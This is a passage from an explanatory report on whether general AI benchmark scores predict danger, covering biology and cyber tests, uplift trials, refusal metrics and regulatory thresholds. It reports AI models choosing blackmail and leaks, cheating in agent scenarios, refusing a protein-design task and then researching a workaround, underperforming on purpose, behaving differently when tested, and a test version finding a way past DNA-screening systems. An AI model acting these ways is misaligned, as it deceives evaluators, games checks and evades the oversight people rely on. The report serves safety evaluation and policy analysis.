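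Conduct also varies widely among models of similar general ability. Three models in the audit by Wang and colleagues had roughly equal scores for general knowledge, but OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

Even tests of a dangerous skill can fail to separate the leading models. In spring 2026 some people argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, because the two had similar scores on several cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that many of those benchmarks were nearly saturated and that some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to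 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The index mostly measures how well a model can write an attack for a known vulnerability. Mythos Preview was clearly better at this than earlier models, but Epoch AI was less sure how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities. Companies found far more vulnerabilities after its release, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them.

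## What does a general score leave out about danger?

General scores give little indication of which of the strongest models is most dangerous, so evaluators also need direct tests. To help someone cause serious harm, a model has to know the relevant facts, solve the practical problems that come up, give advice good enough for that person to succeed, and be willing to help. General benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and problem-solving on harmless tasks. Researchers have studied all four requirements in biology, so most of the examples below come from there.

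### From facts to practical problems

General exams are a fair guide to what a model knows, as the correlations with WMDP suggested. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, also supports this. It tested 12 models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. The 304 questions on specifically hazardous topics ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set (a correlation of 0.93). Most of those 304 were chemistry questions, so the result is less informative about biology.

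Rescuing a failed experiment takes more than knowing facts. A virologist whose cells have died has to work out what went wrong, often from a photograph, and decide what to try next. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measures this kind of troubleshooting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

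To set a baseline, SecureBio asked virologists questions only in their stated areas of expertise. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that they averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. That score is better than it looks, because the multiple-response format requires test-takers to select every correct option. On a question with five options, ticking each one at random would succeed one time in 32, or about 3%.

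| | Date | VCT score | Share of virologists beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own areas | 2025 | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because it scores the model and each virologist on the same questions. The last two rows come from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Other testers have reported slightly higher scores. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 55–61% for the latest models in spring 2026, about the same as teams of top virologists.

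Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few experts, and SecureBio thinks models have absorbed that consensus from papers and online forums better than most individuals have. These results therefore don't mean that a model is a better virologist than any human. SecureBio also found cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. Experts score 22%, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

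VCT also leaves out the most hazardous material. It covers routine laboratory methods, so a high score means that a model could help in a virology laboratory, regardless of the laboratory's purpose.

Even a good troubleshooting question gives the model a neat description of the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test that has models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Images chosen for scientific papers tend to be clearer than what researchers see in the lab, so older tests may have made interpreting lab data look easier than it is.

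### Does the help make people more successful?

A beginner may not know what to ask a model, or may not notice when its answer is wrong. To find out how much a model helps, researchers compare people who have access to it with people who don't. They call the difference uplift.

The uplift can be large on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 27.7% on VCT with AI models and 5.1% with only the internet. Across all the tests, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models.

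*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit Active Site, tested whether this carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block risky requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

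The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

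Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio, which divides the first percentage by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

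Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people completed the cell task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

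Hands-on skill seems to have been a smaller obstacle in the trial than it first appeared. In the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently asked for the right materials, but only 12 produced the right DNA. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt.

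| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well the whole group would have done, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But choosing the pieces is a problem a model can solve on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

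Better advice might lead to more uplift, but only another trial with people can show how much. Anthropic ran a virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to a summary in *RSP Evaluations*, participants averaged a score of 0.27 in the control group and 0.68 with the best version of the model. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. These scores give credit for partly correct work, so they can't be compared with Active Site's count of people who finished every core task.

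A trial with novices also can't show how much a model would help trained people. Anthropic concludes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Even knowing the uplift isn't enough to determine the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to correspond to only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

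### Will the model help?

A model's willingness to help with harm is separate from its ability to do so, and FUSE tests both. It reports three results for each model. Knowledge measures how well the model answers the multiple-choice questions. Defence measures how well it resists when another AI pushes it towards a harmful goal over five rounds of conversation. Harm measures how often it answers single risky questions and how useful those answers would be to an attacker.

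Jin and colleagues keep these results separate because each is misleading alone. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. Another may refuse nearly every request but give dangerously useful answers to the rest. The usefulness of the answers, in turn, means little without knowing how often the model gives them. Multiplying the two gives what Jin and colleagues call expected harm:

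expected harm = (1 − share withheld) × severity of the answers given

The table shows five of the 12 models. Severity and defence are scores out of 100, and a higher defence score is safer.

| | Knowledge questions right | Defence | Share withheld | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
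| Claude Opus 4 | 77% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 82% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 | 67.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm, but for different reasons that a single number would not show. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered everything but less usefully, while DeepSeek V4-Pro withheld about a tenth of its answers and was more useful in the rest.

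Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 had similar knowledge, but their defence scores were 29.7 points apart. Much of that gap may come from a filter around Claude rather than the model itself. FUSE counts an empty reply as a refusal, and Claude returned one in 68% of turns. In the 76 scenarios where Claude replied every time, its defence score was 69.4, only about nine points above DeepSeek V3's overall score. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are a better comparison because both nearly always replied. They also had similar knowledge, but Kimi's defence score was 22.5 points higher.

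The scores are better for ranking models than for judging how safe each one is. An AI model assigned the scores, and on a sample of 50 conversations it rated defence 23.8 points higher on average than three human experts did.

Models that beat every expert on VCT can also differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses high-risk biology requests and answers harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. The four best closed models in *BioTIER* (2026) were all from Anthropic.

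Counting refusals can overstate safety, because a model may refuse and then help anyway. In every run of one protein-design task, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused to help, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

Conduct also includes whether a model follows the rules of its task when nobody asks it to do harm. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

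| | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs, although it scored nearly 90% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had almost the same general capability on Epoch AI's index, but Fable cheated about five times as often. A single scenario could account for that difference, since a model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. The gap between these two models and the bottom two is far too large to come from a single scenario.

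The two most capable models in the tracker cheated least, so conduct and capability may be related. But the results show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good conduct. Cheating on a task is also different from helping an attacker, and a model could avoid one but not the other.

### Why a test result is a lower limit

A model may fail a test because the evaluator didn't elicit an ability it has. This matters more for dangerous capabilities than for an ordinary ranking, because an attacker may try harder than the evaluator did.

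A model can score low because it refuses to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on especially dangerous human pathogens, so its score would be below 10% if each refusal counted as a wrong answer. On the questions it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7%. Those questions may have been easier, but someone who saw only that score of below 10% would badly underestimate what Opus 4 knew.

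Developers can give evaluators a version of a model without its trained refusals. SecureBio tested whether such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol could get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The model reliably found a known way to evade one commercial system, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task, so testing it alone would have measured the safeguards and revealed little about the underlying ability.

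Outsiders can sometimes remove refusals too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so that rate doesn't reliably predict how modified copies will behave. The extra training can also add skills the original model lacked.

Tools and longer attempts can raise results as well, as memory features did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Repeated tries have a similar effect. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

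1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts matter most in cyberattacks, where an attacker can easily make many and see at once whether one has worked. In biology, each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

A model may also score low deliberately. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to check whether a model has refused questions or underperformed on purpose. More generally, models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

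### When a high score overstates the danger

A strong exam result can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if an attacker's main obstacle is something the model can't help with. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, then a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Even a perfect plan would raise it only to 0.5%. A model that also made the laboratory work easier would be much more dangerous, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the steps that experts consider hardest.

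People disagree about how hard the laboratory work is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They estimate that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They also think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

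Active Site's trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned a basic skill, growing cells, within eight weeks. But fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks, even though Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would also have to obtain these and combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial could therefore overstate how far a novice would get alone, although an attacker might have more than eight weeks.

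Safeguards can make a public product less dangerous than its underlying model. Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is available to a small number of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A score that reflects the model's full ability is a better guide to what the partners can do with it than to what the public can.

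Those safeguards can change while the model stays the same. When a biology question triggers Fable 5's filter, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update, meant mainly to stop harmless questions from triggering the filter, reduced these switches by about 85%. Fable 5's score on a general exam doesn't measure whether the new filter still catches dangerous questions.

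## How do companies and governments use general scores in safety decisions?

Companies and governments use general measures of capability in three ways: to decide which models need closer testing, to exempt a model from some of that testing, and to set a limit that developers should not cross. Mistakes have different consequences in each case. A developer wastes some time and money if a high score triggers tests on a harmless model, but nobody looks for the danger if a low score exempts a dangerous one. A badly chosen limit can hold back useful models or push developers towards riskier ways of improving their models.

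Testing a model is worth the cost if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the loss that testing would then prevent, and C is the cost of the tests. If the tests cost $1 million and could prevent a loss of $10 billion, they are worthwhile whenever p is above one in 10,000. A trigger can therefore be crude, as long as it is set low. An exemption needs much better evidence, because it makes sense only when p is below that figure.

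### The EU's test for "high-impact capabilities"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could do harm on a large scale. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also add a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision, which include benchmark results and the number of people the model reaches.

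Under the EU AI Act, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so most developers don't need a benchmark to know whether the presumption applies to their model. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

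Developers can count the operations used to train a model before testing it, but the count is becoming a worse guide to capability as algorithms get more efficient. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only pre-training, the large first stage, partly so that developers wouldn't have to recount after every later adjustment. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, has since become a much larger source of capability, so a count that excludes it would now miss more of what makes a model capable.

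The European Commission must amend the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. According to *Recital 111*, both should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". General benchmarks predict generality and capabilities much better than they predict systemic risk.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested how a benchmark threshold could work. They wrote it for the Commission's science service as outside experts, so it isn't official policy. Their method gives each benchmark b a weight w, which comes from principal component analysis, and adds up a model's weighted scores s:

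total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its total benchmark score reaches that of a chosen reference model. To save effort, evaluators can skip the remaining benchmarks if a model does badly on one. The suggested benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and a subset of SWE-bench Verified.

The choice of reference model matters more than the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example and left the choice to the regulator. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro in 2024, about 20 points below the best models of 2026, so a threshold at its level would now include many models far from the frontier. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A regulator who followed that wording closely would need a newer reference every few months, and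 Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend an update every six months. They don't claim that their measure is enough to establish systemic risk.

A companion study for the Joint Research Centre, the same science service, proposes using capability mainly to decide which models need the more expensive safety tests. Developers would run these tests only on models that exceed a capability threshold or that they intend for high-risk fields. The second condition could cover a specialised biology model that has no general score. But it depends on the developer's intentions, and someone else may use the model differently.

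### Can a low score show that a model is safe?

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can follow to meet the Act's requirements, also gives benchmarks a role in reducing scrutiny. A company can use quick, cheap benchmarks as part of its case that a new model is no riskier than a reference model it has good reason to consider safe. The reasoning is that a model less capable than a safe one can't do more harm.

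This is sensible for a much weaker model, but companies are most likely to use it for a model only slightly below the reference. The correlation between general capability and hazardous biology knowledge that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 gives a rough idea of the error. If the two follow a normal distribution with a correlation of r, and the new model scores Δ standard deviations below the reference, the chance that it knows more hazardous biology is

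P = Φ(−rΔ/√(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. With r = 0.875:

| How far the new model scores below the reference | Chance that it has more hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|
| No gap | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation | 26% |
| One standard deviation | 10% |
| Two standard deviations | 0.5% |

A standard deviation is a large gap here because the 2024 models varied so widely. A one-in-four chance is far too high to justify skipping a direct test based on the general score, even though slightly more knowledge than the reference doesn't make a model dangerous.

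Averaging the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose the reference model scores 70% on each of four benchmarks, while the new model scores 60% on three and 90% on the fourth, a coding test. The new model has the lower average, 67.5%, but is much better at the skill most useful for cyberattacks. Requiring the new model to score no higher than the reference model on any benchmark would prevent this mistake, but only for skills the benchmarks cover.

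The argument also assumes that the two models behave alike and are released to the public in the same way. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that the Code lists propensities as well as capabilities to evaluate, and a low exam score is no evidence about propensities. The reference model may be safe only because of its safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5's safety record would be weak evidence about the risk of releasing the same model without its filters.

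Small gains can also add up. If a company may ignore a gain of one ECI point, and each model it clears becomes the reference for the next, the tenth model could score 10 points above the original reference. Comparing every model with the original would avoid this.

Companies at the frontier have no stronger model to use as a safe reference. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by putting an upper bound on the risk. A benchmark can't support such a bound once a model solves nearly all of its tasks, as Claude Mythos Preview did with METR's.

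### Anthropic's internal index

The leading companies base their main safety thresholds on particular dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers name these capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about development and release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" in similar fields. A high MMLU or ECI score did not cross a threshold in either framework.

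Anthropic uses a general score more directly, to measure the pace of AI progress. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which means roughly a doubling of the usual pace. To measure this, Anthropic fits its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the AECI uses the same statistical method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones. Its scores differ from Epoch AI's. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has an AECI of 179.4 and a public ECI of 174.

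Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a trend of about 13.6 points a year, based on eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out, Mythos Preview would have been only about 2.3 points above the trend, so either the pace had more than tripled or much of the gain was a one-off jump. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was 1.0 point above the trend, within the normal scatter.

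One new model is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The index also measures faster progress from any cause, including a bigger training run, whereas the safety concern is AI speeding up its own development. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised to publish the company's own assessment against its policy.

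Public models' scores can also be out of date for safety decisions. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic had an unreleased model with an AECI of 186.3 in November. That is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or about six months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's researchers can use such a model to build the next one long before outsiders can test it.

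### Should a score limit development?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on a different general measure in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls for developers to agree on levels of pretraining loss that they won't pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. This loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training:

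loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the actual token tᵢ, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the actual token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 47%.

Pachocki argues that loss has remained useful for years while benchmarks became saturated, and that new abilities tend to appear as loss falls. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. In November, its unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

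Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and argued that loss is a good research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
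| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A common limit would also be hard to write, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic's figures are on a different scale, so the table's 0.279 and 0.904 can't be compared. Pachocki acknowledges both problems. A METR employee quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* still considers loss a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently.

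Kaplan agrees that compute is the weaker measure. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure to define which models they cover, and most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish thinks the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

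Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because developers would use smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Mistakes in the rewards can then teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

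Kaplan's alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists them:

- post-training scores such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside evaluators who work inside the company
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor

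This would have caught the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. But developers can measure the ECI only after they have trained a model, so it can't stop them from creating one that is too capable. The delay before internal use partly makes up for that. No one has established which score on either scale is dangerous, so any limit would be partly a guess. A company could also dispute a rival's figure. In Anthropic's comparison, for example, Claude models ran in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the publicly available one.

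It is safer to use a general score as a reason to stop and test a model than as permission to continue. If o3's score had triggered a review that found nothing, OpenAI would have lost some time. But o3 would have passed without a review if GPT-4.5's loss had been the only limit.

### The incentive to score low

Developers normally want high scores, but they have a reason to want a lower one if a high score would bring legal duties or halt a project. Kaplan argues that this is a particular problem for loss. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last part of pretraining, adding a second training objective or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could lower its ECI only by selling a worse model or misreporting the results.

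A weak test setup can lower a model's ECI score without changing the product. A developer could therefore report a low-effort score to a regulator and advertise the maximum-effort score. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. Regulators can prevent this by specifying the effort, tools and number of attempts, and by comparing the scores in a company's legal filings with those in its marketing.

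Hobbhahn and colleagues see the same risk in letting developers assess themselves, and suggest standard instructions and possibly private benchmarks. Private questions make it harder to prepare for a test, but a model that recognises the test could still underperform. Evaluators with access to internal results are more likely to notice this. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require them.

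A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. On that view, the company relies on its own judgement in both cases, and the score mainly affects how much it has to explain.
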